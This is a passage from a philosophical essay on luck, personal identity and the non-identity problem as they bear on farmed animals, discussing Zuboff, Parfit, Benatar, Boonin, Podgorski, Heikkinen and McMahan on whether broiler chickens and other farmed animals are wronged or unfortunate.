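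Adlam argues that rationality does not require giving each colour a credence of one in seven, though doing so seems natural. In her view, such credences mainly reflect our goals. If every duplicate bets against having green hair, six of the seven will win. That makes the bet a good policy for someone who wants as many duplicates as possible to win, but it is not evidence about which duplicate you are.

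The vet's case is worse, because this pure kind of uncertainty is possible only when all the candidates feel exactly the same from the inside. Being a vet presumably feels nothing like being a hen, and the vet was never in doubt about which she was. Another of Pruss's readers pointed out that the argument needs someone who is aware of being an observer and knows how humans differ from insects, but hasn't yet noticed whether they are a human or an insect.

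Pruss replied that the order in which people learn things may not matter, and often it doesn't. A doctor can set aside a test result she already has and ask how likely it was, because she knows how often such tests come out positive. But the vet has no comparable record of how often beings like her turn out to be human. She has only the rule that she should treat herself as a random sample, which the two sides dispute. Until someone gives her a better reason to follow that rule, she should keep judging chickens by their brains and behaviour.

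### Zuboff's hotel

Arnold Zuboff, a philosopher at University College London, starts from different odds and draws a more surprising conclusion. In *One Self* (Zuboff, 1990), he supposes that about 200 million sperm competed to reach the egg you came from. On the ordinary view of what a person is, you would never have existed if a different sperm had reached it. Each of your parents also had to come from one particular sperm, which makes the odds against you 200 million cubed, or 8 septillion (an 8 followed by 24 zeros) to 1, before counting any grandparents.

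Zuboff imagines a vast hotel with a drugged sleeper in every room. In the hard game, the organisers toss a coin 75 times for each sleeper and wake only those whose tosses match a particular pattern. (Zuboff treats the odds against a match as equal to the odds against being born, though equalling those odds would take about 83 tosses.) In the easy game, they wake everyone. You wake up, and two visitors disagree about which game was played. Zuboff thinks you must conclude it was the easy game, since otherwise you would almost certainly still be asleep.

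Zuboff thinks your birth calls for the same inference. On the ordinary view, you exist because you won the hard game. On the view he calls universalism, you won the easy game, because any conscious being would have been you. He holds that an experience is yours only because of its immediacy, the way it is felt from within, and every experience has that. He concludes that one subject has all the experiences in the world, including the hen's. He compares this subject to a novel, because two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* are still one novel with one Huck.

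We don't notice that we are everyone because no single brain connects everyone's experiences. In *An Introduction to Universalism*, Zuboff asks you to imagine a button that briefly cuts communication between the halves of your brain. Tonight you press it and send a concert to one half and a boring lecture to the other. If a stroke had disabled either half, you would have experienced what reached the other. Zuboff concludes that you experience both, even though each seems to be your whole evening.

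Daniel Kolak reached a similar view. In *I Am You* (1986), he writes that we are all different human beings, with different bodies and memories, but that those differences may not be borders between persons. In a later book with the same title, he states outright that we are all the same person and offers this as a foundation for global ethics.

### Does the easy game follow?

Zuboff is right about the hotel, but the sleepers there exist before anyone tosses a coin, and you did not exist before your conception. This matters on his own account of coincidence. A roulette ball always stops at some number, and the result is remarkable only if someone picked that number independently of it. He thinks you count as picked because you are yourself "win or lose". But if another sperm had won, you would not have existed to lose. The word "I" refers to you only once the conception has succeeded, much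 as "the number that came up" refers to a number only once the ball has stopped.

He can reply that an event may be improbable even if nobody would have been around to notice if it hadn't happened. That is true, and your conception was improbable. But each of the other 200 million possibilities was also improbable, and anyone who holds the ordinary view expects one of them to happen.

People who accept the self-indication assumption can't dismiss him so easily. They already treat their own existence as evidence for theories that make it more likely, and universalism, on which every conscious being is you, makes it as likely as any theory can. But other theories make it equally likely, such as that your soul was waiting for a body and would have entered whichever child your parents had, or that God was determined to create you. Odds alone can't decide between these and universalism. They also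 can't support a theory that makes no sense, and many philosophers would say universalism makes no sense because it implies that one subject both is and is not in pain at the same moment.

Zuboff once had to repair a similar argument. He had argued that there must be many universes because we are lucky to have one suited to life. In 1974 the logician Robert Stalnaker objected that someone who survives a long game of Russian roulette can't conclude that many others have been playing. Zuboff came to agree in 1981. Other games don't make a player's survival any likelier unless that player would have been whoever survived, and Zuboff took this as a further reason to believe universalism. Someone who doubts universalism could just as well give up the inference to many universes.

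The concert example is a better argument because it doesn't depend on odds. It may well show that one person can have two experiences at once without being aware of having both. But the two halves of your brain share a body and a past, and will work together again when you release the button, while the reader and the hen have nothing like that in common.

### If the hen is me

If Zuboff is right anyway, the exchange claim is too modest, because I am the hen, not just someone who might have been her. It is also no longer surprising that I find myself human, because I find myself in all the cages as well.

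On this view, the complaint that one creature unfairly got a good life and another a bad one disappears, because there is only one subject, who gets both. If a woman has toothache on Monday and a holiday on Tuesday, nobody thinks that Monday was unfair to her. But the hen's pain is then mine. Zuboff infers that self-interest should extend to every conscious organism. He adds that altruism would be impossible, and that ideas of individual rights and moral responsibility rest on a mistake.

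Universalism therefore leads to the luck argument's conclusion without the premise about unfairness, but farmers could also use it as a new defence. People accept painful operations for later benefits. If the subject who suffers in the shed also enjoys the cheap chicken, the suffering might be worth accepting. A guardian who cared only about the bird could no longer object that the benefits go to somebody else. She would have to argue that the benefits are too small to justify the suffering, which may not be difficult when one person eats so many birds.

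It is also doubtful whether the hen's pain would be mine in a way that could move me. I will never remember it or be able to pull my foot away from what causes it. Zuboff accepts that I lack these connections to the hen, but thinks their absence hides the truth about who I am. Derek Parfit thought such connections matter more than who I am.

### Parfit on what matters

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued for reductionism, the view that a person's existence over time consists of a brain, a body and a series of related physical and mental events, with no deep further fact about identity. His best-known argument that identity is unimportant uses a divided brain. Surgeons transplant each half of my brain into a new body, and two people wake up with my memories and character. They are two different people, so they can't both be me, and there is no reason to say that one of them is me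 and the other isn't. Yet it would be strange to dread this operation as I dread death, since my relation to each of them contains everything I care about in ordinary survival.

Zuboff thinks that both patients are me and that everyone else is too. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological connection, such as memory, intention and lasting character traits, rather than identity. On his view, the hen is not me, and I lack the connections to her that would give me a self-interested reason to care about her, because she has none of my memories and will carry out none of my plans.

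But reductionism also makes the boundary around my own life less important. Parfit wrote that his life had once seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end. When he came to accept reductionism, the walls disappeared, other people seemed closer, and he cared more about the rest of their lives and less about the rest of his own. Someone else could accept reductionism and care less about their own future without caring any more about hens.

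Parfit thought that reductionism also affects fairness. If the divisions between lives are less deep, we may give less weight to how good and bad things are distributed between them and more weight to total suffering. We may also ask about fairness within a single life, since later pleasures may not fully compensate for earlier pain when the two are weakly connected. A broiler chicken probably remembers and anticipates much less than a person. If so, a comfortable first week does little to make up for suffering in her last.

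## Whether an animal bred for farming can complain of the life it was given

### The lucky few and the unborn

Richard Dawkins writes at the start of *Unweaving the Rainbow* (1998), "We are going to die, and that makes us the lucky ones," because most possible people will never be born. Human DNA allows for so many combinations that these possible people outnumber the grains of sand in Arabia, and some of them would have been greater poets than Keats. Dawkins thinks that people who were born against such odds have no right to whine about dying.

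A broiler chicken's conception was as unlikely as a person's. If that is enough to make someone lucky, then the chicken is lucky too, and perhaps she has no right to complain about the shed. Defenders of farming have made a similar argument for more than a century.

In *Does Death Make us the Lucky Ones?* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher grants that unlikelihood alone is no reason for gratitude. Some lives may be too bad to be grateful for, however unlikely they were, though he thinks there are fewer of these than philosophers have supposed. So even if the broiler's existence was very unlikely, we can't say whether she is lucky to exist until we know whether her life is good for her.

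Dawkins's lottery also seems to need losers. A raffle winner is lucky compared with the people who bought tickets and won nothing. Dawkins calls the losers in the lottery of birth "unborn ghosts", but no such ghosts exist, so nobody is missing out. Danaher answers that the living can be lucky without being compared with anyone. He claims only that his life contains good things and that he was extremely unlikely to get them, not that existing is better for him than not existing would have been.

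### Better than never existing?

Many people do want to make that comparison. They say that a hen in a good sanctuary is better off than if she had never hatched, and that a hen in a cage is worse off. John Broome has an argument that implies neither can be true. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, set out its premises, which look like this when applied to the sanctuary hen:

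1. Suppose that existing is better for her than never existing.
2. Then never existing is worse for her than existing.
3. If one situation is worse for her than another, it would still be worse for her if it came about.
4. So if she had never existed, that would have been worse for her.
5. But if she had never existed, there would have been no hen for it to be worse for.
6. So existing cannot be better for her than never existing.

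Swapping "better" and "worse" gives an argument that a life of constant agony is no worse for a hen than never existing, which is much harder to believe. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, imagine two futures that are equally good for people alive now. The same number of people are born later in each, but they are different people, with excellent lives in one future and hellish lives in the other. If existing is never better or worse for anyone than never existing, the hellish future is worse for nobody. Someone who also thinks an outcome can only be worse if it is worse *for someone* would have to say that the hellish future is no worse than the excellent one.

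Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reject step 3. They think that being better for someone is a relation between two states of affairs and an individual. States of affairs are abstract, so we can compare them even if one never comes about, but the individual has to exist. The sanctuary hen exists, so existing can be better for her than never existing. If she had never hatched, nothing would have been better or worse for her, because there would have been no individual for the relation to hold of. They suggest working out which comparisons are true by imagining a guardian angel who cares only about this hen. The angel would want her to exist, for her sake, if her life would be good, and not to exist if it would be miserable.

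Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve object that this account makes the comparison end at a strange point. Suppose the angel is deciding whether to create someone who would have an awful life. Never existing is better for that person while the decision is open, but not once the angel has irrevocably decided against creating them, because then there is no one for it to be better for. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve prefer to say that never existing can be worse for a merely possible person, if we can describe that person definitely enough. Their example is the children Nelson and Emma Hamilton might have gone on to have if Nelson had survived Trafalgar.

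That would bring back Dawkins's unlucky ghosts, the possible individuals who are never born. If a hatchery cancels an order, we can describe in detail the chicks it would have produced, but it is hard to believe that anyone is worse off for not being one of them, because there is only a description and no chick to be badly off. The disappearing comparison is odd, but it seems less odd than saying that chicks who never existed are worse off.

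Parfit thought we could avoid the comparison, because causing someone to exist may be good for them without being better for them than never existing. On this view, a hen's life is good for her if the good things in it outweigh the bad, and a miserable life is bad for her even though never existing would not have been better for her. Her life can then be a matter of luck in the weaker sense that writers on justice use, which requires only that she did nothing to earn the good or bad in it, and not that anyone lost out by never being born.

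### Benatar's asymmetry

David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm. He compares a world in which someone exists with one in which she never does.

| | She exists | She never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

Benatar argues that never existing is better than existing as far as pain is concerned, and no worse as far as pleasure is concerned, because someone who never exists isn't deprived of anything. He concludes that even a life with a single pinprick of pain and a great deal of joy is worse than no life. He supports this asymmetry by pointing to common reactions. For example, we feel sorry for people suffering on a distant island, but we don't feel sorry that an empty island has no happy people on it.

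If Benatar is right, breeding an animal never benefits it, even on the best farm. But his argument also implies that sanctuary hens and humans are harmed by being brought into existence, so it does little to explain what is wrong with farming in particular.

Most of Benatar's critics deny the asymmetry. Draper, in *Benatar and Beyond*, accepts it but denies that never existing is therefore better. Even if a missing pleasure isn't bad, having the pleasure could still be an advantage, since something good is normally better than something merely not bad. Benatar replies with an analogy in which Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly, while Healthy cannot recover quickly but never falls ill. Quick recovery is good for Sick, but it doesn't make him better off than Healthy, who never needs it. This would be a good reply if pleasure were only a cure for something bad, but a hen who enjoys the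 sun on her feathers isn't recovering from anything.

The reaction to the empty island also has a less drastic explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes Jan Narveson's remark that we are in favour of "making people happy" but neutral about "making happy people". Someone can agree with Narveson that nobody has a duty to create happy chickens and still think that a happy chicken has a good life.

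### The pig's interest in bacon

If a good life benefits the animal who lives it, farmers may claim some credit for providing it. D. G. Ritchie asked in 1895 whether there would be any well-fed sheep or cattle in a world of vegetarians. A year later Leslie Stephen wrote, "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon". Stephen thought the pig's life was worth having despite its early death.

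Heikkinen (2025), in *Can We Eat Animals Whose Existence Depends on It?*, quotes both of them and their contemporary Henry Salt, a campaigner for animals who called this reasoning the "logic of the larder". Salt answered that slave-breeders had made the same argument. It would also excuse almost anything parents did to their children, and even cannibals who bred their victims for food.

Salt also thought that the comparison behind the defence was nonsense. Someone who already exists may be glad to have lived, but nobody can argue "from the abyss of the non-existent". This objection is close to Broome's argument, and it weakens the defence less than Salt hoped. Heikkinen points out that the farmer only has to claim that existing is *not worse* for the pig than never existing, rather than better, and if Broome is right, existing is never worse.

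The slave-breeder is a bigger problem. Loren Lomasky, who defended a version of Stephen's argument in 2013, replies that people have rights that pigs lack, such as the right not to be killed. But if that difference is real, it could by itself justify eating pigs, and there would be little need to mention what the pig gains. Podgorski, in *The Diner's Defence*, calls the position precarious. The defence is needed only if the pig's interests count, and it avoids justifying the slave-breeder only if they count differently from ours in exactly the right way.

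### The non-identity problem

The modern form of the defence relies on a puzzle about choices that affect who will exist, not on a claim that the pig should be grateful. Parfit's *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017) introduces the puzzle by comparing two women. One of them, Ruth, is pregnant. Unless she has a painless treatment, her child will die of a disease at forty instead of living to eighty. Refusing the treatment would plainly be worse for her child.

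Clare is not pregnant yet. If she conceives now, her child will have the same disease and die at forty. If she waits two months, she will have a child who lives to eighty. Most people think she ought to wait. But if she doesn't, her child can't say that waiting would have been better for him, because his forty years are well worth living and the child she would have had later would have been somebody else.

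The same reasoning applies to a laying hen:

1. An act wrongs the hen only if it makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
2. Without the egg industry, she would never have existed.
3. If her life is worth living, she is no worse off than if she had never existed.
4. So if her life is worth living, the egg industry does not wrong her.

Most philosophers call this a problem because each premise looks true and the conclusion looks false. Premise 2 doesn't require origin essentialism, since it is only about what would in fact have happened. Its weakness is that "the egg industry" covers many separate acts, from choosing a breed to filling a cage, and the hen's existence depended on only some of them.

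### A slower breed and a bigger shed

Suppose a farmer can order 1,000 broiler chicks of either a fast-growing breed or a slower one. The fast birds would have lives worth 10 each, and the slower birds would have lives worth 30 each. (These numbers are invented, with zero as the point below which a life is not worth living.) He orders the fast breed. None of his birds would have been better off if he had ordered the slower breed, because they would never have hatched, and 1,000 different birds would have had the lives worth 30.

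Once the chicks have arrived, the farmer could open a second shed and give them twice the space, which would raise the value of each life from 10 to 18. He decides not to. In this case the same 1,000 birds would have had the extra space, so each of them is worse off by 8.

| What the farmer does | Each bird gets | Under the alternative | Can his birds say "I would have been better off"? |
|---|---|---|---|
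| Orders the fast breed | 10 | 30, for other birds | No |
| Keeps hatched birds in one shed | 10 | 18, for the same birds | Yes |

An act can harm someone who does not exist yet, so the question is not simply whether a farmer acts before or after the birds hatch. In Parfit's example, someone leaves broken glass in a wood, and a century later a child steps on it. The child would have walked there anyway, so she has been harmed in the ordinary way. Likewise, a builder who leaves a sharp edge on a feeder harms the bird who cuts herself on it next year, if the hatchery would have sent the same chicks anyway. A law requiring more space for all future flocks would be a mixed case, because farmers would order fewer chicks, or order them on different days, and many of the birds who enjoyed the space would not otherwise have existed.

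We may still be able to object to the fast breed. Parfit suggested that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. If we extend this to birds, ordering the fast breed makes things worse even though it isn't worse for any bird. The principle doesn't apply when the numbers change, and with chickens they probably would. Slower birds take longer to reach slaughter weight and eat more before they do, so the farmer might be able to afford only 300 of them. Total welfare would then fall from 10,000 (1,000 × 10) to 9,000 (300 × 30), although the average bird would be three times as well off. People who care about the total and people who care about the average would disagree about which flock is better.

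Parfit's later paper gives a good reason to doubt that the fast birds could complain of something else, such as disrespect or a violation of their rights. Unlike Clare, Sarah can have only children who have the disease and will die at forty. Most people think it isn't wrong for her to have a child if she will love it. But Clare treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers. So if Clare acts wrongly and Sarah doesn't, the reason must be that Clare could have had a healthier child instead, not anything she does to her child.

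The same applies to two farmers, one of whom can buy only fast-growing chicks while the other can buy slow-growing ones too. Suppose both buy the fast breed and treat their birds identically, and the birds' lives are worth living. If only the farmer with a choice acts wrongly in buying the fast breed, he does not wrong his birds by doing so. They could not object to his choice on their own behalf, though a neighbour could still object to it.

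### Lives not worth living

All of this assumed that a fast-growing bird's life is worth 10. If it is worth −10, premise 3 no longer applies and the defence fails by its own standard. The bird still can't say that she would have been better off as a slower breed, but her life has been bad for her, and the people who created her could have chosen not to. The slower birds who never hatched can't make a similar complaint about missing good lives. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, calls this pattern the procreation asymmetry: we are required not to create miserable people, but not required to create happy ones.

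Stephen was writing before factory farming, and his bargain looks much worse now. Podgorski wants to defend eating meat, but his defence excludes eggs from American battery cages. A hen in one can't spread her wings or bathe in dust, and workers have often cut off part of her beak without anaesthetic. Podgorski does not think such a life is remotely worth living. His best candidate for a life worth living is that of American beef cattle, who graze for about seven months but still suffer branding, castration and slaughter.

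Godfrey-Smith (2022), in *Food and Farming*, proposes a test. After you die, would you rather come back as an animal of this kind or not come back at all? He would rather not come back than return as an intensively farmed pig or chicken, and he has not met anyone who definitely feels the opposite. He admits the test is imperfect, partly because it is unclear what sort of mind we should imagine having. Someone who pictures five weeks in a dim shed may add a dread of confinement that a chicken doesn't feel, or leave out the leg pain that she does feel. The test is therefore a good way to find out what we already believe about these lives, but it can't replace evidence about how the animals feel.

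A broiler with sound legs is a harder case to judge than a caged hen. The defence of farming depends on the broiler's life being worth living, and people who make that defence ought to have some evidence that it is.

### What Boonin accepts

If the animals' lives are worth living, one option is to accept the conclusion. David Boonin does this in *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People* (2014), after arguing that all the ways of escaping it fail. He imagines Wilma, who conceives a child with a disability. She could have taken some pills and conceived a different, healthy child, but she couldn't be bothered. According to Parfit, Boonin agrees that Wilma makes things go much worse but denies that she acts wrongly, because her choice is worse for no one. He compares her to someone who could save a distant child's life by giving a small sum to charity and doesn't. Most people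 think giving the money would be better, but they don't think keeping it is wrong.

Boonin admits that other cases are more troubling. In one, a rich society chooses an energy policy that is slightly cheaper than a safe one, and five hundred years later toxic waste leaks and kills tens of thousands of people. Those people would never have existed under the safe policy, so the cheaper one was not worse for them. Boonin also accepts that choosing the cheaper policy was not wrong, a claim he calls the "Even More Implausible Conclusion".

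If he is right, a farmer does nothing wrong by ordering fast-growing chicks if their lives are worth living. Parfit replies that it is wrong to make things go much worse when an alternative would be worse for nobody, violate nobody's rights and have no other moral flaw. This seems right about Wilma, who only had to take some pills. It doesn't settle the choice of breed, because slower-growing chicken costs more, which is worse for whoever pays. But the dispute is then about how much more people should pay for chicken to give birds better lives, and pointing out that these would be different birds no longer settles it.

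### After the bird has hatched

Boonin's conclusion defends farmers less than it may seem to. Dorf argues in *Animal Agriculture and the Non-Identity Problem* that most of the harm in farming doesn't raise the problem. Some harms are "baked into" the animal. Hens bred to lay huge numbers of eggs suffer from calcium deficiency and prolapses, and turkeys bred for size suffer from it even if someone rescues them. But when farmers take calves from their mothers or send animals to slaughter, those animals already exist. A farmer might never have bred a calf if he hadn't planned to do these things to her, but she will still exist if he changes his mind.

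Dorf's parallel with slavery explains what was right in Salt's reply. Some people born into slavery would never have existed without it, and some of them may have had lives worth living, but their owners still had a duty to free them. Their existence depended partly on the plan to exploit them, but not on anyone carrying it out. Dorf explains in *Nonidentity Redux and a Comment on Animal Equality* that he and Sherry Colb have since based a fuller reply on an asymmetry between failing to create living beings and harming them.

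An animal can have a complaint about its treatment even when the harm comes from its breed. A broiler can't claim that she would have been better off with different parents, but if brighter light and cleaner litter would have spared her some of the pain in her legs, she can complain that the farmer did not provide them.

Slaughter is the hardest act to defend in this way, since it always comes after the animal exists. Mund (2023) examines it in *Contingent Existence, Worthwhile Lives, and Humane Animal Slaughter*, using an imaginary farm where the animals are as happy as possible. Calvin orders a chicken from Frank, a farmer, so Frank breeds one more bird, Connie. She has a pleasant year, and then Frank kills her humanely. If he had kept caring for her, she would have had five more pleasant years.

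Mund first tests a principle drawn from the non-identity problem, that an act is not wrong if the individual it affects has a life worth living, nobody else is wronged, and the agent could have done nothing better for that individual. Mund adds a further condition because of a case from Alastair Norcross, in which Angry Alastair will stab you tomorrow unless he slaps you today. The slap is therefore the best thing he can do for you today, but he ought to do neither. Under the added condition, the act must still be the best one for the individual if we assume that the agent will go on to meet his obligations to that individual.

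Calvin passes this test because he had no way to bring Connie into existence and also give her a longer life. Frank's decision to breed her passes too, but his decision to kill her fails because he could have kept her alive. Frank might say that killing her was kinder because he would otherwise have turned her out to starve. But Mund thinks that people who knowingly create dependent animals owe them care, and Frank can't excuse one wrong by threatening a worse one. This duty has limits, so killing Connie might be permissible if keeping her alive meant that Frank's child went without essential medical treatment, but not if it meant that Frank had to give up foreign holidays and a second car.

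The other principle comes from Lomasky, who looks at the practice as a whole. If killing is a necessary part of a practice that has made Connie better off than if the practice had never existed, then perhaps killing her does not wrong her, at least if she has no rights. Mund imagines a society in which people buy pets and painlessly kill them whenever a holiday or a house move makes them inconvenient. These pets owe their short, happy lives to the practice, but their owners still wrong them. Lomasky could reply that the pet trade could continue without the killing, while Frank's farm could not. Mund answers that this difference matters to the future animals who would benefit if the practice continued, but not to whether the animal being killed is wronged, since she has already had her benefit.

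Godfrey-Smith is more sympathetic to judging the whole. He thinks we should assess breeding, keeping and killing as one policy, because a farmer is responsible for an animal's entire life. On that approach, a good life with an early, painless end might be acceptable. But he also grants that a farmer who has raised an animal can still spare it. That seems to me the difficulty with using the approach to defend killing, because breeding Connie and letting her live would be better for her than the policy Frank follows. Frank can say that he could not afford it, but that defence rests on the cost, and the good year he gave her does not show that the cost is too high.

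Some philosophers doubt that a painless death is bad for an animal that has no desires about its future. If they are right, Frank did not harm Connie by killing her. Mund assumes that death does harm her, and notes that it seems to harm human infants, who also lack such desires.

### The farmer and the diner

Podgorski thinks Calvin's position is the key to a better defence of eating meat. He concedes nearly everything vegetarians usually argue for, including that animals have the same moral status as humans and that killing them harms them. His defence covers only diners. A pig called Dickey can complain that the farmer put him in a tiny cage, because the farmer could have bred him and then treated him better. But the diner whose order led the farmer to breed Dickey could not have got him a better life, because the diner's only alternative was to order something else, and then Dickey would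 not have existed.

A single purchase can matter even if farmers don't respond to each sale. Suppose they respond only to every ten-thousandth chicken sold, and then raise another 10,000. A shopper has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing 10,000 extra birds to exist, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken. Podgorski accepts this, but argues that the effect is mostly on which birds exist, because farmed animals live such short lives that farmers learn of a sale too late to change how they treat those already alive.

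Podgorski tests the defence on a human case. An oracle tells you that buying a bar of chocolate will start a chain of events that leads to the birth of a boy called Theodore. His family will abuse him and he will die young, but his life will be worth living and he will be glad to be alive. Podgorski thinks it is permissible to buy the chocolate. If Theodore were going to exist anyway and your purchase would only cause him more abuse, buying it would clearly be wrong.

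Heikkinen replies that shoppers are usually in Clare's position, choosing between products that will bring different animals into existence, and rarely between one animal and none. A shopper deciding between fast-growing and slower-growing chicken indirectly makes the farmer's choice of breed. Podgorski thinks that either purchase is permissible if both birds' lives are worth living, partly because buying one chicken doesn't stop anyone from buying the other later. Heikkinen answers that money spent on one can't be spent on the other, and that a principle this lenient would also excuse us for leaving future generations a ruined climate.

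The defence also has an awkward result for vegetarians who drink milk. A dairy cow first gives birth at about two and may produce milk until she is between four and six, so the farmer has time to respond to demand by making the same cow pregnant again. Buying milk may therefore harm a cow who already exists, while buying beef mostly brings new cattle into existence. Heikkinen adds that even if buying meat is permissible, the buyer may still have to help the animals in other ways, such as by voting for a ban on slaughter.

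### With no better life available

Heikkinen's most useful example has no farmer. In the future, people order chicken with a click, and a machine prints a fertilised egg. The bird that hatches grows quickly and in some discomfort, then dies after a few weeks because its heart is only just strong enough to last that long, and robots do the rest of the work. The bird's life is barely worth living, and nobody could have given this same bird a better one.

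If an act can wrong a creature only by making it worse off, this bird has no complaint. Heikkinen expects readers to be uneasy anyway, and imagines a human version in which people breed children with painful diseases who all die naturally at seven, and harvest their kidneys to save others. The children live in something like a kindergarten, with the best possible care, and their lives are worth living. Hardly anyone will think this is acceptable.

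If the breeders could have created healthier children instead, Parfit could explain why what they did was wrong without identifying a victim. But it would still seem wrong if these were the only children they could create. Perhaps creating children as a supply of kidneys wrongs them by treating them merely as a means. That would distinguish the breeders from Sarah, who wants her child for its own sake, though her child could not have had a better life either. If so, a creature can be wronged even if its life is worth living and it could not have had a better one. Whether the printed chicken is wronged then depends on whether it is also wrong to treat a chicken merely as a means, and many people who would never farm children think it isn't.

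The answer is clearer when a life is not worth living. People who choose to create a hen whose life is mostly pain can wrong her by doing so, and she is unlucky in the weaker sense, because she did nothing to earn such a life. Neither claim requires that she missed a better life or that another being got it instead. Most farmed birds also differ from the printed chicken, because someone could have treated them better after they hatched.

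The luck argument compares the bird's life with the reader's, so it does not depend on whether she could have had a better one. The non-identity problem therefore does not answer the claim that the gap between their lives is unfair, though it does limit whom she can blame for being worse off.

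## Whether it is a misfortune to be an animal

According to one story, the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart would not move his cat when he found it asleep in his favourite armchair, because he pitied it for being a cat and not a person. Most people don't share his pity. They may think a cat's life contains less of value than their own, but they don't think a healthy, well-fed cat has had bad luck.

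The luck argument begins with the claim that the broiler's life is far worse than the reader's. If this means only that her life contains less good, the same is true of McTaggart's cat and of the happiest hen in a sanctuary. If it means that her life is going badly, we need to know what standard a life must fall short of to count as going badly.

### Well-being and fortune

McMahan's *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (1996) distinguishes an individual's level of well-being from its fortune. Its level of well-being is how good its life is, and its fortune, in his technical sense, is how that level compares with some standard. A contented dog has a low level of well-being because it has no access to knowledge, creative work or the deeper kinds of friendship. The dog may still be flourishing, though a human adult at the same level would be very badly off.

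McMahan was writing mainly about people whose very severe cognitive disabilities date from conception or soon after, and who lack self-consciousness and hardly respond to anyone. Most of us think a person in this condition is unfortunate, but a dog with similar capacities is not. McMahan looked for a standard that would support both judgments and came to doubt that there is one. He apologised in advance for the pain this would cause families, and his claims do not apply to milder disabilities.

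### What is normal for the species

The obvious standard for misfortune, the average for the species, gives odd results when things go badly for everyone. Hardly anyone would have counted as unfortunate in periods when nearly all human lives were short and brutal, and a hen would not be unfortunate to live in a cage if most hens did. Levy's test for bad luck had the same problem.

McMahan's improved version, the Species Norm Account, compares an individual's well-being with the higher levels that the normal mental capacities of its species make possible. Caging every hen in the world would not lower this standard for hens, because it would not change what a hen's brain allows her to enjoy. On this account, a person with a severe cognitive disability is unfortunate and an ordinary dog need not be, which is what most people think.

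Infants with anencephaly, who lack cerebral hemispheres and never become conscious, are one difficulty for the account. They fall further below the human norm than anyone else, but nothing can go well or badly for them. A defender can restrict the account to conscious beings. McMahan's imaginary chimpanzee is harder to deal with.

In one thought experiment, scientists alter a chimpanzee's genes so that it develops the mind of a ten-year-old child. Some years later, this Superchimp suffers brain damage that reduces it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee, and it lives contentedly among other chimpanzees. By the norm for its species, its life is now going well. Yet if a ten-year-old child suffered the same loss, we would think the child's condition tragic, however contented the child was.

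The philosopher Eva Kittay replied that species can affect how bad a loss is. Ross (2020), in *Five Misguided Attempts to Defend Speciesism*, discusses Kittay's example, in which a drug has made a man as fast as a cougar. If he and a cougar both slow to the speed of a good human sprinter, he can enter races again, but the cougar can no longer hunt. Ross points out that a cougar in a zoo would not starve. The loss is worse for the wild cougar because she has to catch her food, and we can know that without knowing her species.

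McMahan also imagines enhanced chimpanzees breeding until they outnumber ordinary ones. The norm for the species rises, and the ordinary chimpanzees become unfortunate although nothing in their lives has changed. Ross makes this look even stranger by adapting a case from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Explorers discover a huge population of dogs on Mars with minds like ours, so the dogs on Earth are now far below the norm. A week later, a disease the explorers brought kills every Martian dog, and the dogs on Earth, which have noticed none of this, are fortunate again.

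### What the individual could have been

Perhaps species matters only because it limits what an individual could have been. The Individual Possibility Account compares a creature's well-being with what it could have enjoyed if it had been born with the best mind possible for it. A person with brain damage from an accident early in development could have had normal capacities, but a dog could not have been born with a mind much better than the one it has.

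Like the exchange claim, this account depends on what might have been true of this very individual, and it has a similar problem. If a person's disability comes from their genes, different genes might have produced a different person. The account would then imply that one person is unfortunate and another with an identical disability is not, just because their disabilities had different causes.

Someone could reply that a person would survive the genetic change. But then a dog might survive one too, and every dog would be unfortunate for not having had a genetically enhanced mind. McTaggart would have been right to pity his cat, but every human being, including him, would also be unfortunate, since we could all have been cleverer.

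### Capacities lost and never gained

McMahan makes progress by considering what people lose. Suppose that Bertrand Russell and a very dull man each have a stroke that leaves them with the well-being of a contented dog, and that a third person has been in that state since birth. McMahan thinks that Russell is the most unfortunate of the three and the person born that way the least. They all belong to the same species and have the same level of well-being, so the species norm can't explain the difference in misfortune.

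The Peak Capacity Account can explain Russell's case, because it measures each individual against the highest capacities they have ever had, and Russell's were the highest. It also explains why the Superchimp is unfortunate after its brain damage. But it fails for a baby whose brain damage prevents any further development. This child's capacities never exceed a baby's, so the child may never fall short of their own peak, even at the age of thirty.

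McMahan therefore adds potential. On his preferred view, the Native Potential Account, the standard is the highest capacities an individual has achieved or "natively had the potential to achieve". The injured baby lost the potential for an adult mind and so is unfortunate. A healthy newborn also falls far short of its potential, but it hasn't yet had the chance to develop, and McMahan counts only potential that has been lost or wasted. He also has to give lost capacities more weight than lost potential, since he thinks Russell is worse off than the injured baby.

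Suppose two babies have the same very limited capacities and neither will ever develop further. One has a brain injury and the other was born with a disability. McMahan's account implies that only the injured baby is unfortunate, which many people will find hard to accept. He defends this by asking which baby we should help if surgeons could repair the injured brain or enlarge the other one, but not both. He thinks repair is more important. Someone who would toss a coin to decide has no reason to accept his view.

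McMahan admits that he cannot say exactly what counts as potential. Even a healthy child needs care and teaching to develop a normal mind. If eye transplants were routine, we would say some people born blind had the potential to see. If a drug supplied a chemical that someone's brain lacked, we might say it awakened abilities the person already had. It is not obvious why grafting new brain tissue is so different from these cases. Ross adds that an acorn can't become an oak without water and sunlight, which also come from outside.

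If a treatment could give a hen a much larger brain, McMahan would need a reason to deny that she had the potential for one. Otherwise every untreated hen would be unfortunate, and McTaggart's pity would be reasonable after all. No such treatment exists, but it would be odd if inventing one made all the world's hens unfortunate.

### Species as a comparison class

McMahan allows that comparison with others sometimes matters. He would be better off if he could fly, but he isn't unfortunate, because nobody else can fly either. Someone among the poorest tenth of Americans may reasonably feel unfortunate even if she is better off than 95% of the world's population. And if everyone else became vastly more intelligent overnight, you would be unfortunate even though your own mind was unchanged.

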